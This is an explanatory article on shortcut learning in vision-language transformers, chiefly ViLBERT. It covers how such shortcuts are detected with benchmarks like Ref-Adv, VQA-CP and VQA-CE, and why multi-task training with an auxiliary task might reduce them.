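# Multi-task learning as a defence against shortcut learning in vision-language transformers

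## What are shortcut learning, ViLBERT and multi-task learning?

Vision-language transformers are neural networks that take an image and text as input and produce an answer that depends on both, such as a reply to a question about a photograph. Sometimes they learn a rule that gives the right answers on their training examples for the wrong reasons, which researchers call shortcut learning. One proposed remedy is multi-task learning, in which the model is trained at the same time on a second task that the shortcut does not solve. Most early tests of this remedy date from 2019 to 2022, and many used ViLBERT, a vision-language transformer from 2019.

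### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A model might be shown a photograph of a café table with a pastry and a blue fork on it, and correctly pick out the pastry when given the phrase "the pastry next to the blue fork". If the phrase is changed to "the blue fork next to the pastry", the model may still pick out the pastry. *Words aren't enough, their order matters* (Akula, Gella and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a similar picture, in which models prefer the pastry whenever the phrase contains the word "pastry", whatever the word order. If most training phrases containing the word describe a pastry, picking the pastry whenever the word appears earns a high score, and training does little to replace that rule.

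*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data drawn the same way, but fails when the data change. Let $P$ be the distribution that generates the training pictures, phrases and correct answers, and let $R_P(f)$ be the average error of a rule $f$ on fresh examples from $P$. A distribution shift is a difference between $P$ and the distribution $Q$ behind the test data, and data from $Q$ are then called out-of-distribution. A shortcut has a small $R_P(f)$ but a large $R_Q(f)$, while the intended rule has a small error under both.

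Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, the more familiar failure. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source, so an ordinary test set exposes it. A shortcut works on both, so that test doesn't expose it. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when the layout changes, because it learned location rather than shape. At least three rules fit the original images equally well: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in those images indicates that the experimenters intended the network to use shape.

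So a rule is a shortcut only relative to some shift in the data. A model that picks the pastry whenever the word occurs would still work if the lighting or tableware changed, but it would fail if people more often mentioned a pastry while describing something else.

### How ViLBERT works

In *ViLBERT*, Lu, Batra and colleagues (2019) extended BERT, a language model that processes all the words of a text together, to handle images as well. The model's name is short for Vision-and-Language BERT. A separate network, an object detector, draws a box around each object it finds in the image, and ViLBERT uses the 10 to 36 highest-scoring boxes rather than raw pixels. Each box becomes a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the detector found inside it. To this vector the model adds an encoding of the box's position, computed from the coordinates of two opposite corners and the fraction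 of the image that the box covers. One further vector represents the whole image.

The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token also becomes a vector, the sum of a learned vector for the token, an encoding of its place in the sequence, and an encoding of the text segment it belongs to. The model therefore receives information about word order. If a trained ViLBERT treats "the pastry next to the blue fork" and its reversal alike, the cause is its training, which did not teach it to use that information, rather than its architecture.

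Regions and tokens then pass through two parallel stacks of transformer layers, one stream for the image and one for the text. The working part of such a layer is attention, which lets each element of a sequence draw on the others. The layer computes three vectors for every element: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ for the length of a key, this is

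$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

In an ordinary layer all three matrices come from the same stream, so words attend to words and regions to regions. At certain depths ViLBERT has co-attention layers instead, in which the two streams exchange their keys and values:

$$\text{image stream: } \mathrm{Attention}(Q_{\text{img}},K_{\text{txt}},V_{\text{txt}}), \qquad \text{text stream: } \mathrm{Attention}(Q_{\text{txt}},K_{\text{img}},V_{\text{img}}).$$

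For example, the query of the box around the fork might match the keys of "blue" and "fork" most closely. The layer then mixes mostly the values of those two words into the box's vector. In the other stream, the word "fork" can gather information from the boxes in the same way. Through these exchanges, the model can link words to the parts of the image they refer to, which researchers call grounding. The text goes through considerably more layers than the image before the first exchange because the detector has already done much of the image processing.

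Before anyone trains ViLBERT for a particular use, it goes through pretraining on Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million images from the web with captions taken from the text that web pages attach to them. (Some links had broken by the time Lu and colleagues downloaded the data, so they trained on about 3.1 million pairs.) The pretraining combines two exercises:

- In masked prediction, the procedure hides about 15 per cent of the words and of the image regions, and the model has to reconstruct them from what remains. For a word it predicts the word. For a region it predicts a distribution over kinds of object, and the loss measures how far this lies from the detector's own output for that region.
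- In image-text matching, the model receives an image with a caption and predicts whether they belong together. The mismatched pairs come from replacing the image or the caption with a random other one.

Neither exercise depends much on word order. A random caption usually mentions different things, so the nouns are often enough to spot the mismatch.

Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to a task by adding a small output layer and training the entire network further on that task's data.

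*LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) closely resembles ViLBERT. It also encodes detected objects and words separately, then joins them through attention in both directions. Tan and Bansal pretrained it on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs, using question answering as well as masked prediction and matching.

### Referring expressions, VQA and GQA

The pastry example belongs to the referring expression task, in which a model is given an image and a phrase and must pick out the region the phrase describes. For a street scene and the phrase "The blue bike behind the red car", the right output is the box around the bike. *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2015) introduced RefCOCOg, the main dataset here. The version Akula and colleagues used has 80,512 phrases for training, 4,896 for development and 9,602 for testing. ViLBERT computes a matching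 score for every candidate box and returns the box with the highest score. The answer counts as correct if the intersection over union of that box and the true one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is more than 0.5. Akula and colleagues gave their models the annotated boxes as candidates, about eight per image, so the comparison depends only on how well the models choose among boxes and not on the quality of a detector's boxes.

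In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image with a word or short phrase. Given a photograph of some fruit and the question "What color is the banana?", it might output "yellow". A model could guess that answer from the question alone. In the first version of the standard VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41 per cent of the questions that began with "What sport is". To counter this, *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced a second version, which pairs most questions with two similar images that call for different answers. It contains about 1.1 million image-question pairs, each with ten human answers. ViLBERT scores 3,129 possible answers instead of composing its own. It multiplies its summary vectors for the image and the text element by element, and a small network turns the product into the scores.

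GQA is a VQA dataset whose questions were written by a program instead of people. In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) started from scene graphs, which are human annotations that list the objects in a photograph, their attributes and the relations between them. Their software uses these graphs to fill in question patterns. A typical input is a photograph with the question "Is there a bag to the right of the green door?", and the output is "no". The full set has 22 million questions about 113,000 images. Hudson and Manning also drew a balanced set of 1.7 million questions from it by thinning out the most common answers to each kind of question, so that guessing would succeed less often.

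Because software wrote the questions, each one comes with a record of the reasoning that leads to its answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the steps are to select the tables, filter for the white one, move along the relation "on" to the apple, and query its colour. GQA also links words in the questions and answers to the image regions they refer to. A model can be trained on the questions and answers alone, but it can also be trained to predict these annotations.

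### Training one model on several tasks

Multi-task learning means training one model on several tasks at once, with most of its parameters shared. In the usual design, the shared parameters form a trunk, and each task has its own small output layer, called a head. In ViLBERT, the trunk is the whole two-stream network, and the heads are the layers that score boxes or answers. The design dates from the 1990s, and *One Model, Many Skills* (2026), a study of models that analyse computer code, describes it as the most widely used strategy for multi-task learning with pretrained models.

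Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters of the trunk and $\theta_t$ those of the head for task $t$. Each task has its own loss $\mathcal{L}_t$, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on that task. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_s,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_s,\theta_t), \qquad \lambda_t\ge 0 .$$

In some projects every task counts equally. Chen, Zhang and Yang (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish these from projects that add tasks only to improve a primary one, and a defence against shortcuts is of the second sort. It has a main task, whose performance matters, and an auxiliary task, which is there to influence what the model learns. With one of each, the loss is $\mathcal{L}_m(\theta_s,\theta_m)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a(\theta_s,\theta_a)$. Training moves each parameter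 against the gradient of this sum, and the gradients show how far the influence can reach:

$$\nabla_{\theta_m}\mathcal{L}=\nabla_{\theta_m}\mathcal{L}_m, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_s}\mathcal{L}=\nabla_{\theta_s}\mathcal{L}_m+\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_s}\mathcal{L}_a .$$

The auxiliary loss does not appear in the first expression, so it can affect the main task only by changing the trunk, which determines the image and text features available to the main head. Even if the trunk comes to encode word order because the auxiliary task requires it, the main head may still use the word "pastry" alone. The auxiliary head can be discarded after training.

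The weighted sum is easiest to compute when every example has labels for every task, but examples from separate datasets rarely do. A RefCOCOg phrase, for instance, has no GQA answer. The common solution is to alternate between tasks, drawing each mini-batch (a small group of examples that produces one update of the parameters) from a single task. In *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2015) gave each task $i$ a mixing ratio $\alpha_i$ and picked the next task at random with probability $\alpha_i/\sum_j\alpha_j$. Each update changes the trunk and the chosen task's head, and leaves the other heads unchanged. The ratios can be very unequal. Their best English-German translation system trained with a small grammar-parsing task used a ratio of 0.01 for parsing, or one parsing batch for every hundred translation batches.

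Changing a task's mixing ratio has nearly the same effect as changing its loss weight. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares a model that minimises $\mathcal{L}_1+2\mathcal{L}_2$ on evenly mixed batches with one that draws single-task batches with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The second model's average gradient is $\tfrac13(\nabla\mathcal{L}_1+2\nabla\mathcal{L}_2)$, which points in the same direction as the first model's, but each of its individual updates uses the gradient of only one task.

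The ratio of batches drawn from each dataset matters a lot when the datasets differ in size. Akula and colleagues trained ViLBERT on RefCOCOg together with 1.42 million GQA questions. If they had drawn batches in proportion to the size of each dataset, only about one batch in nineteen would have come from RefCOCOg, the main task. If the datasets take equal turns instead, the model goes through the small dataset many times for each pass through the large one and may overfit the small one.

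Transfer learning trains a model on tasks one after another instead of together. ViLBERT's pretraining and fine-tuning follow this pattern, and a further stage can be added, such as training on GQA before RefCOCOg. Only the main loss is active in the last stage, so nothing makes the trunk retain what it learned earlier. Multi-task learning keeps the auxiliary loss active until training ends.

Whether joint or sequential training works better seems to depend on the amount of data. *When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning* (Weller, Seppi and Gardner, 2022) compared the two on pairs of tasks from GLUE, a suite of nine English text datasets. Joint training tended to work better when the main task had fewer training examples than the supporting task, and sequential training when it had more. This rule held in 49 of the 53 pairs where the difference was statistically significant.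 By this rule, RefCOCOg, which has 80,512 phrases, should do better in joint training with the much larger GQA. But the rule comes from text-only models and ordinary test sets, so it may not apply to images or shifted data.

### Two kinds of auxiliary task

An auxiliary task can be another dataset with its own inputs. When a model trains on GQA alongside RefCOCOg, for example, it sees a phrase and an image in one batch and a question and a different image in the next, and the two tasks share only the trunk. Because the second task adds new images and sentences, an improvement could come from what it requires the model to learn or simply from the additional data. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with a different second task that supplies a similar amount of data without the same requirement.

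The auxiliary task can also be an extra prediction on the same input, so that each example has the form $(x, y_m, y_a)$, with one input and two labels. The model processes a GQA question and its image once; one head predicts the answer, while another predicts the reasoning steps or the image regions the words refer to. Both losses enter every update, so no mixing ratio is needed. This adds no images or sentences, so a gain cannot come from seeing more of them, though the extra labels do carry information that the answers lack. However, somebody has to supply $y_a$ for the main task's own examples. GQA has such labels because software generated its questions from scene graphs, but most collections of human-written questions lack them.

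## How can one tell that a model is using a shortcut?

An ordinary test set doesn't expose a shortcut, so researchers need test items on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. In the referring expression task, the simplest way to find out whether a model ignores word order is to shuffle the words.

### Shuffling the words of a phrase

Before ViLBERT existed, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, trained two models from scratch on RefCOCOg phrases with the words shuffled, and tested them on shuffled phrases too. One model, CMN, splits each phrase into a subject, a relation and an object, so word order should matter a great deal to it. It found the right box for 67.5 per cent of the shuffled phrases, compared with 70.5 per cent when trained and tested on intact phrases. The other model's accuracy fell from 68.4 to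 63.0 per cent.

They also trained and tested CMN on images alone, without phrases. It picked the right box 41.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20.4 per cent for random guessing. This is probably because Mao and colleagues, who collected RefCOCOg, only used objects that shared the image with others of the same type. Types of object that usually appear only once in an image are therefore rarely the target, and a model can learn to rule them out without any text.

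Because these models trained on shuffled phrases, the experiment measures how well a model can do on RefCOCOg without word order. It doesn't show whether a model trained on intact phrases has learned to use word order. To test this, Akula and colleagues trained four models on intact phrases and shuffled only the test phrases. CMN lost 3.0 points, and MattNet, a more flexible successor, lost 3.2. GroundNet, which relies on a separate grammar parser, lost 8.2. ViLBERT lost the most, falling 12.2 points from 83.6 to 71.4 per cent.

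A large drop in performance when the words in a phrase are shuffled suggests that the model uses word order, since a model that ignored it would lose nothing. But the models had never seen shuffled phrases, so part of the drop may come from the strangeness of the input. Cirik and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the training phrases as well. A small drop is also ambiguous, because the model may ignore word order or most of the phrases may make sense without it.

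### Ref-Easy, Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv

Akula and colleagues tested how many phrases need their word order by showing each test item, with its words shuffled, to five crowdworkers, who chose among the boxes in the image. In 83.7 per cent of the items, at least three of the five found the right box. These 8,034 items make up Ref-Easy, and the remaining 1,568 make up Ref-Hard. "The larger of two giraffes" is easy because people can understand it with the words in any order. "A chair with a purse hanging from it" is hard because the same words in a different order could describe the purse.

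More than four fifths of the standard test score therefore comes from phrases that don't test word order. Ref-Hard tests word order, but its phrases come from RefCOCOg, and a model could get many of them right by picking the kinds of object that are usually the target.

Ref-Adv (not the 2026 benchmark of the same name) is meant to prevent that shortcut. For each Ref-Hard item, Akula and colleagues took the boxes that people had most often confused with the right one and asked three workers to write a new phrase for each box, reusing at least three nouns or adjectives from the original phrase. The chair phrase, for example, became "The purse which is hanging from a chair". They kept a new phrase only if at least two of three other workers found the intended box from it. This left 3,704 phrases about 976 images.

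People have little trouble with any of the three sets when the words are in their proper order. On 100 phrases from each, with three workers per phrase and a majority deciding, they scored 98 per cent on Ref-Easy, 95 on Ref-Hard and 96 on Ref-Adv. With samples this small, differences of two or three points mean little, and the Ref-Adv figure owes something to the filter, which had already removed the phrases that confused people. Still, the models do much worse:

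| Model | Full test set | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.80 | 67.11 | 54.47 | 42.90 |
| CMN | 69.40 | 69.55 | 68.63 | 49.50 |
| MattNet | 78.51 | 80.96 | 65.94 | 54.64 |
| ViLBERT | 83.63 | 85.93 | 72.00 | 70.90 |

CMN illustrates why Ref-Hard isn't enough to detect a shortcut. It does almost as well on Ref-Hard as on Ref-Easy, which looks like good use of word order, but it loses 19 points on Ref-Adv, where the target changes. ViLBERT, by contrast, loses 14 points between Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard, and only one more on Ref-Adv.

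Some of those 14 points may have nothing to do with word order. Ref-Hard phrases are longer than Ref-Easy phrases (10.2 words on average, against 8.0), and fewer of their targets are people (21 per cent, against 37 per cent). Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv contain nearly the same mix of objects, so the comparison between those two is less confounded.

It also allows a rough check on whether a model uses word order at all. If a model's choice depended only on which words occur, and a rewritten phrase used exactly the same words as the original, the model would pick the same box both times and be right at most once. Its scores on Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv could therefore add up to at most about 100 per cent. The totals are 97 for GroundNet, 118 for CMN, 121 for MattNet and 143 for ViLBERT. The ceiling is approximate because the rewritten phrases add and drop some words, but ViLBERT's total is hard to explain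 unless the model uses word order on a good share of the items.

Shuffling the words in each phrase gives similar evidence. Akula and colleagues tested ViLBERT on 1,500 phrases from each set, first intact and then shuffled. Its score fell from 86.4 to 75.1 per cent on Ref-Easy, from 72.7 to 51.1 on Ref-Hard, and from 71.1 to 50.2 on Ref-Adv. (Deleting everything except nouns and adjectives had a similar effect, with 56.6 per cent on Ref-Hard.) The drop on Ref-Easy roughly indicates how much unfamiliar input alone lowers the score, since people can do without the word order there. Even if that accounts for 11 of the 22 points lost on Ref-Hard, it leaves about 10 unexplained.

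ViLBERT makes only partial use of word order. A model that narrowed the choice to the two objects mentioned and then picked one at random would score about 50 per cent on Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv, which is roughly what ViLBERT scores on shuffled phrases. If ViLBERT used word order correctly on a share $u$ of the intact phrases and guessed between the two objects on the rest, its score would be $u+\tfrac12(1-u)$. A score of 72 per cent would then mean that $u$ is about 0.44. Real errors are more complicated, but the estimate gives a sense of how far ViLBERT is from people, who score 95 per cent.

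### Changing which answers are common

In VQA, the best-known shortcut is to guess the answer from the question alone. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built a test for it called VQA-CP, short for "changing priors". They pooled the training and validation questions of the standard VQA dataset and grouped them by opening words and answer. For instance, all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group. They then put each whole group into either a new training set or a new test set. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

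A model that guesses from the frequency of answers in training will mostly be wrong on test data where those frequencies differ. A baseline that always gave the most common training answer for each question type scored 32.1 per cent on the ordinary split of VQA's second version, but 8.8 per cent on VQA-CP. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, fell from 59.7 to 36.3 per cent.

Researchers later developed many training methods for VQA-CP, and the scores rose. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) found that much of the improvement could come from exploiting how Agrawal and colleagues had built the dataset. Within each type of question, the test answers are roughly the inverse of the training answers, so "no" is common in the test if "yes" was common in training. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the image, recognises the type of question from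 the first few words, and picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It answered 83.3 per cent of the yes/no questions correctly and 49.3 per cent of the number questions, more than any published method in their comparison.

They got a similar result with a real model, BUTD, a standard VQA model of the time that attends to detected objects but isn't a transformer. When they discarded its top-ranked answer and used the second-ranked one, its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 43.0 to 82.4 per cent.

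Two common practices had hidden this. VQA-CP came without a validation set, so most researchers chose their settings using the test scores. They also checked performance on ordinary data only after retraining the model on the standard VQA dataset, where the answers are more balanced and a method that inverts them has little effect. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set and tested the same trained model on both kinds of data.

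One baseline penalises BUTD for giving a high score to the correct answer when the question is paired with a random image. This raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 38.8 to 55.4 per cent, above the best published result listed for comparison (52.0). But accuracy on the held-out questions fell from 64.7 to 54.2 per cent, a loss of 10.5 points. Retraining the model on the standard dataset would have made the loss look like only 2.7 points.

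Teney and colleagues still saw a use for VQA-CP. They recommended testing the same trained model on both the shifted test and held-out data, and concentrating on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, since these are harder to get right by a trick. With a weaker penalty, their baseline gained 2.0 points on such questions in the shifted test and lost 2.3 on the held-out data, which they took as a sign of some real improvement.

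Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, avoided a wholesale inversion of the answers. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, keeps GQA's training data and divides up its validation and test questions. It groups questions by both their type and their subject, so that questions about the colour of roses and of violets are in separate groups. To keep only groups with uneven answers, it uses the normalised entropy

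$$\bar e=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of answer $i$ and $d$ is the number of possible answers. This equals 1 when all answers are equally common, and the benchmark keeps groups below 0.9. Within a group, an answer belongs to the "tail" if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer, and to the "head" otherwise. "Red" may then be a head answer for roses and a tail answer for violets.

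To check that tail accuracy detects reliance on common answers, Kervadec and colleagues trained BUTD on the balanced version of GQA and on the raw one. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 60.7 per cent after balanced training and 59.8 per cent after raw training, but accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6 and 18.3 per cent respectively.

A model can also score low on the tail because unusual objects may be hard to recognise. When Kervadec and colleagues gave a transformer the true list of objects instead of a detector's output, its accuracy barely depended on how rare the answer was. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from imperfect vision, either because the model mistakes rare things for something else or because it falls back on a common answer when the visual evidence is weak. The researchers found some sign of this fallback in LXMERT, which gave a head answer to a quarter of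 the tail questions, but misidentifying the object could produce the same error.

Shortcuts can also combine words in the question with objects in the image. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) searched the VQA training data for such rules. One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and an object detector finds a racket. It is right for 98 per cent of the 667 training questions it matches. The search kept about 1.12 million rules, each of which matched at least about eight training questions and was right at least 30 per cent of the time. Roughly 90 per cent of them used both words and objects.

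The VQA-CE benchmark evaluates models on counterexamples, the 63,298 validation questions where every matching shortcut rule gives the wrong answer. In one, a racket is visible but the question asks about the sports field in the background, and the answer is "soccer". ViLBERT scored 39.2 per cent on the counterexamples and 80.5 per cent on the 147,681 questions where at least one rule is right.

That difference overstates ViLBERT's use of shortcuts, because "yes" and "no" are less often the correct answers among the counterexamples, so lucky guesses are rarer. A more direct test is to compare the model's answers with those of a single rule. For example, one rule gives "skateboarding" when the question contains "this", "what" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation questions and is wrong on four. ViLBERT gave the same answer as the rule on all 31.

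VQA-CE and GQA-OOD also let researchers retest the methods developed for VQA-CP. Dancette and colleagues examined seven that had gained between 5 and 20 points on VQA-CP, and none gained more than 0.5 points on the counterexamples. On GQA-OOD, none of three such methods improved tail accuracy. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2021) reported in *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* that no method for reducing shortcuts had yet made a significant gain on either benchmark. Success on one kind of shift may therefore be weak evidence that a method, including multi-task learning, will succeed on another.

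### Testing on another dataset

A model can also be tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Nobody designed the shift between the two datasets, so a method can't be tailored to it. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, trained ViLBERT and ALBEF, a later vision-language transformer, separately on each of four datasets and tested them on all four. The datasets were the second version of VQA, GQA, Visual Genome (whose questions describe whole images or parts of them) and VizWiz (photographs and spoken questions from visually impaired people). For each test set, they compared a model trained on that dataset with models trained on the others. All the models compared answered the same test questions, so a drop in performance can't come from one test set being harder than another.

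Every model did worse on unfamiliar data. On VQA, a version of ALBEF that writes out its answers scored 72.1 per cent after training on VQA and 50.3 after training on GQA. The smallest drop in the main comparison was 5.3 points, for ALBEF on Visual Genome after training on VQA. The largest drops were on VizWiz, where the same version of ALBEF scored 47.1 per cent after training on VizWiz and at most 19.8 after training on any other dataset.

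The drop in score on a dataset the model wasn't trained on has two possible explanations that have nothing to do with its understanding of images. One is that the standard ViLBERT can only choose from a fixed list of answers taken from its training data. A list made from VQA contains the right answer to only 65 per cent of the Visual Genome questions. Agrawal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions whose answers appeared in both datasets' lists. On GQA's questions, ViLBERT scored 63.1 per cent after training on GQA and 48.5 after training on VQA. On VQA's questions, it scored 71.7 per cent after training on VQA and 52.4 after training on GQA. So the missing answers didn't explain the drop.

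The other explanation is the scoring, which compares strings of text and may reject "table" when the reference answer is "on table". Only a model trained on the same dataset learns the expected wording. Agrawal and colleagues had five people judge each of ViLBERT's answers to 10,000 questions per dataset (1,440 for VizWiz), and accepted an answer if at least four approved. Accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points. On most datasets it rose more for the models trained elsewhere, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

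The remaining drop is real, but it reflects more than shortcut use, because the datasets differ in many ways. Some errors look like guesses from the question. ViLBERT trained on Visual Genome sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing to protect his head, although he had no head protection. Agrawal and colleagues also tested ViLBERT on VQA-CP, where it scored about 43 per cent, 24 points less than on the ordinary split. Other errors depend on how people phrase the question. In VQA, questions with the answer "chair" mostly ask what someone is sitting on, while GQA asks for a kind of furniture, and ViLBERT's accuracy on that answer fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Others may reflect a missing skill, because VQA gives a model less practice in combining facts, which GQA questions such as "Are there both bison and zebras in the image?" require.

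### A higher score and a smaller gap

If a new training method raises ViLBERT's score on shifted data by three points, it may have weakened a shortcut, or it may have made the model better at recognising objects, which helps on any data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75 per cent when the data change, and another that falls from 90 to 76. The second model still scores higher on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points rather than 5.

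A simple model makes the difference clearer. Let a network solve a share $r$ of the items by the intended rule, whatever the data, and use a shortcut on the rest. If the shortcut is right with probability $p$ on ordinary data and a lower probability $q$ on shifted data, the two accuracies are

$$A_{\text{ord}}=r+(1-r)p,\qquad A_{\text{shift}}=r+(1-r)q,$$

and the gap between them is $(1-r)(p-q)$. Better object recognition may raise $p$ and $q$ equally, which improves the shifted score but leaves the gap as it was. If the network uses the intended rule more often, $r$ rises and the gap shrinks. A smaller gap is therefore the evidence for less relative dependence on the shortcut, and a higher shifted score isn't enough. But the gap also shrinks if the network merely gets worse on ordinary data and $p$ falls, so the two scores have to be reported with it.

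GQA-OOD's relative gap is the difference between head and tail accuracy, divided by tail accuracy. During training, RUBi adds a temporary branch that receives only the question, to keep the main model from learning to guess the answer from the question alone.

| Model | Head | Tail | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 | 16.6% |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 | 7.9 | 15.9% |
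| BUTD with RUBi | 40.8 | 35.7 | 5.1 | 14.3% |

LXMERT is much better than BUTD on rare answers, and better by about as much on common ones. The gap between its scores on common and rare answers is slightly smaller than BUTD's in relative terms but slightly larger in points, so there is little reason to think that it depends less on common answers. RUBi reduces the gap by either measure, but it loses more than six points on questions with rare answers, which it is meant to help with. VQA-CE shows the same pattern for ViLBERT as LXMERT's row does for LXMERT. ViLBERT beats BUTD by 5.3 points on the counterexamples, but it still scores 28.5 points lower on them than it does overall, compared with 29.6 for BUTD.

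With enough models to compare, one can work out how large a gap to expect. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and found that, for models without special robustness training, accuracy on ordinary data predicts accuracy on shifted data closely. They write $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a model with ordinary accuracy $x$. For a model $f$ and a version $f'$ trained with the new method, they define

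$$\rho(f')=A_{\text{shift}}(f')-\beta\big(A_{\text{ord}}(f')\big),\qquad \tau(f')=A_{\text{shift}}(f')-A_{\text{shift}}(f).$$

Effective robustness ($\rho$) is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy expected from its score on the original data. Relative robustness ($\tau$) is how much the training method raises accuracy on the shifted data compared with a plain model. A useful method needs both to be positive, but one can be positive while the other is negative. On one test with video frames, classifiers trained to withstand deliberately altered images had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points, but $\tau$ averaged −8.5 points among those with a common architecture that could be compared directly with a plain model. On average, these classifiers lost less accuracy than expected when the data changed, but were still less accurate on the changed data than the plain model.

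Estimating $\beta$ takes dozens of models, and Akula and colleagues had four. With so few, it is more practical to compare the gap between Ref-Easy and Ref-Adv, along with both scores, before and after the change in training. Differences in phrase length or object type then matter less, because both versions of the model are tested on the same two sets. Ordinary ViLBERT has a gap of 15.0 points, and a second training task would need to narrow it without lowering either score.

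## Why should a second task discourage a shortcut, and when should it not?

Training on relational questions can stop ViLBERT from picking the pastry whenever the word "pastry" occurs only if it changes the trunk's features so that the main head learns a different rule. Researchers have proposed that the auxiliary loss might do this by keeping features in the trunk that the shortcut ignores, by reducing the number of examples the model needs to learn those features, or by limiting overfitting.

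### Keeping features that the shortcut ignores

Once a model has learned a shortcut, most of the training data do little to correct it. If the model gives the right box a probability $p$ and the loss is $-\log p$, the gradient with respect to the box's score is $p-1$, which is close to zero wherever the shortcut already makes $p$ close to 1. Large gradients then come only from the minority examples, the few on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a language model has to find a path through a graph. The shortcut removes so much of the training signal that the model fails to learn the intended task even on ordinary data.

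The auxiliary loss has its own gradient, which doesn't shrink when the main task's shortcut succeeds. If the model needs spatial relations to answer GQA questions, dropping them from the trunk raises the auxiliary loss, and training restores them. The main head can then use a feature that the main task alone wouldn't have produced. Caruana (1997) called this eavesdropping in *Multitask Learning*. It can happen when a feature helps both tasks but is easy to learn through one and hard to learn through the other. In the simplest case, the auxiliary task is to predict the useful feature itself.

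The main head may still not use such a feature. In one experiment, Caruana built two artificial tasks, the first solvable by A or B and the second by A or C. When training on either task alone was equally likely to reach either of its solutions, joint training usually reached A for both. He then changed the first task so that training on it alone always led to B. Joint training still led to B for that task, and usually to C for the second, even though training on the second task alone was equally likely to reach A or C. If B is a strong shortcut, an auxiliary task of this kind won't stop the model from learning it.

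### Learning from fewer examples

Two tasks that depend on the same feature can supply more information about it than either does alone. In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana gives an example with a hidden feature $F$ and a visible input $A$, each true or false. One task's label is "$A$ or $F$", and the other's is "not $A$, or $F$". The first label depends on $F$ only when $A$ is false, and the second only when $A$ is true, so a network that learns both tasks gets information about $F$ from every example.

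Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. For a neural network whose tasks share a set of features, the number of examples per task that suffices for good generalisation grows as

$$O\!\left(a+\frac{b}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $b$ measures the complexity of the possible feature sets, and $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known. To take invented numbers and ignore the constant, let $a$ be 100 and $b$ be 10,000. One task then needs 10,100 examples, two tasks need 5,100 each, and ten tasks need 1,100 each. (Kervadec and colleagues later derived a sample-complexity result for predicting a question's reasoning steps.)

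Baxter's theorem covers new examples from the same tasks and new tasks from the same family, so its guarantees don't extend to shifted data. It is relevant to shortcuts because of the minority examples. A few hundred phrases in which the pastry isn't the target may be far too few to teach a network about word order from scratch, but they might be enough to teach the main head to use word order that the trunk already encodes.

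### Limiting overfitting

A large network can also memorise its minority examples one by one and use the shortcut for everything else. It then makes no training errors, so the main loss does not push it to stop using the shortcut. A trunk shared with a second task may be less able to do this memorising.

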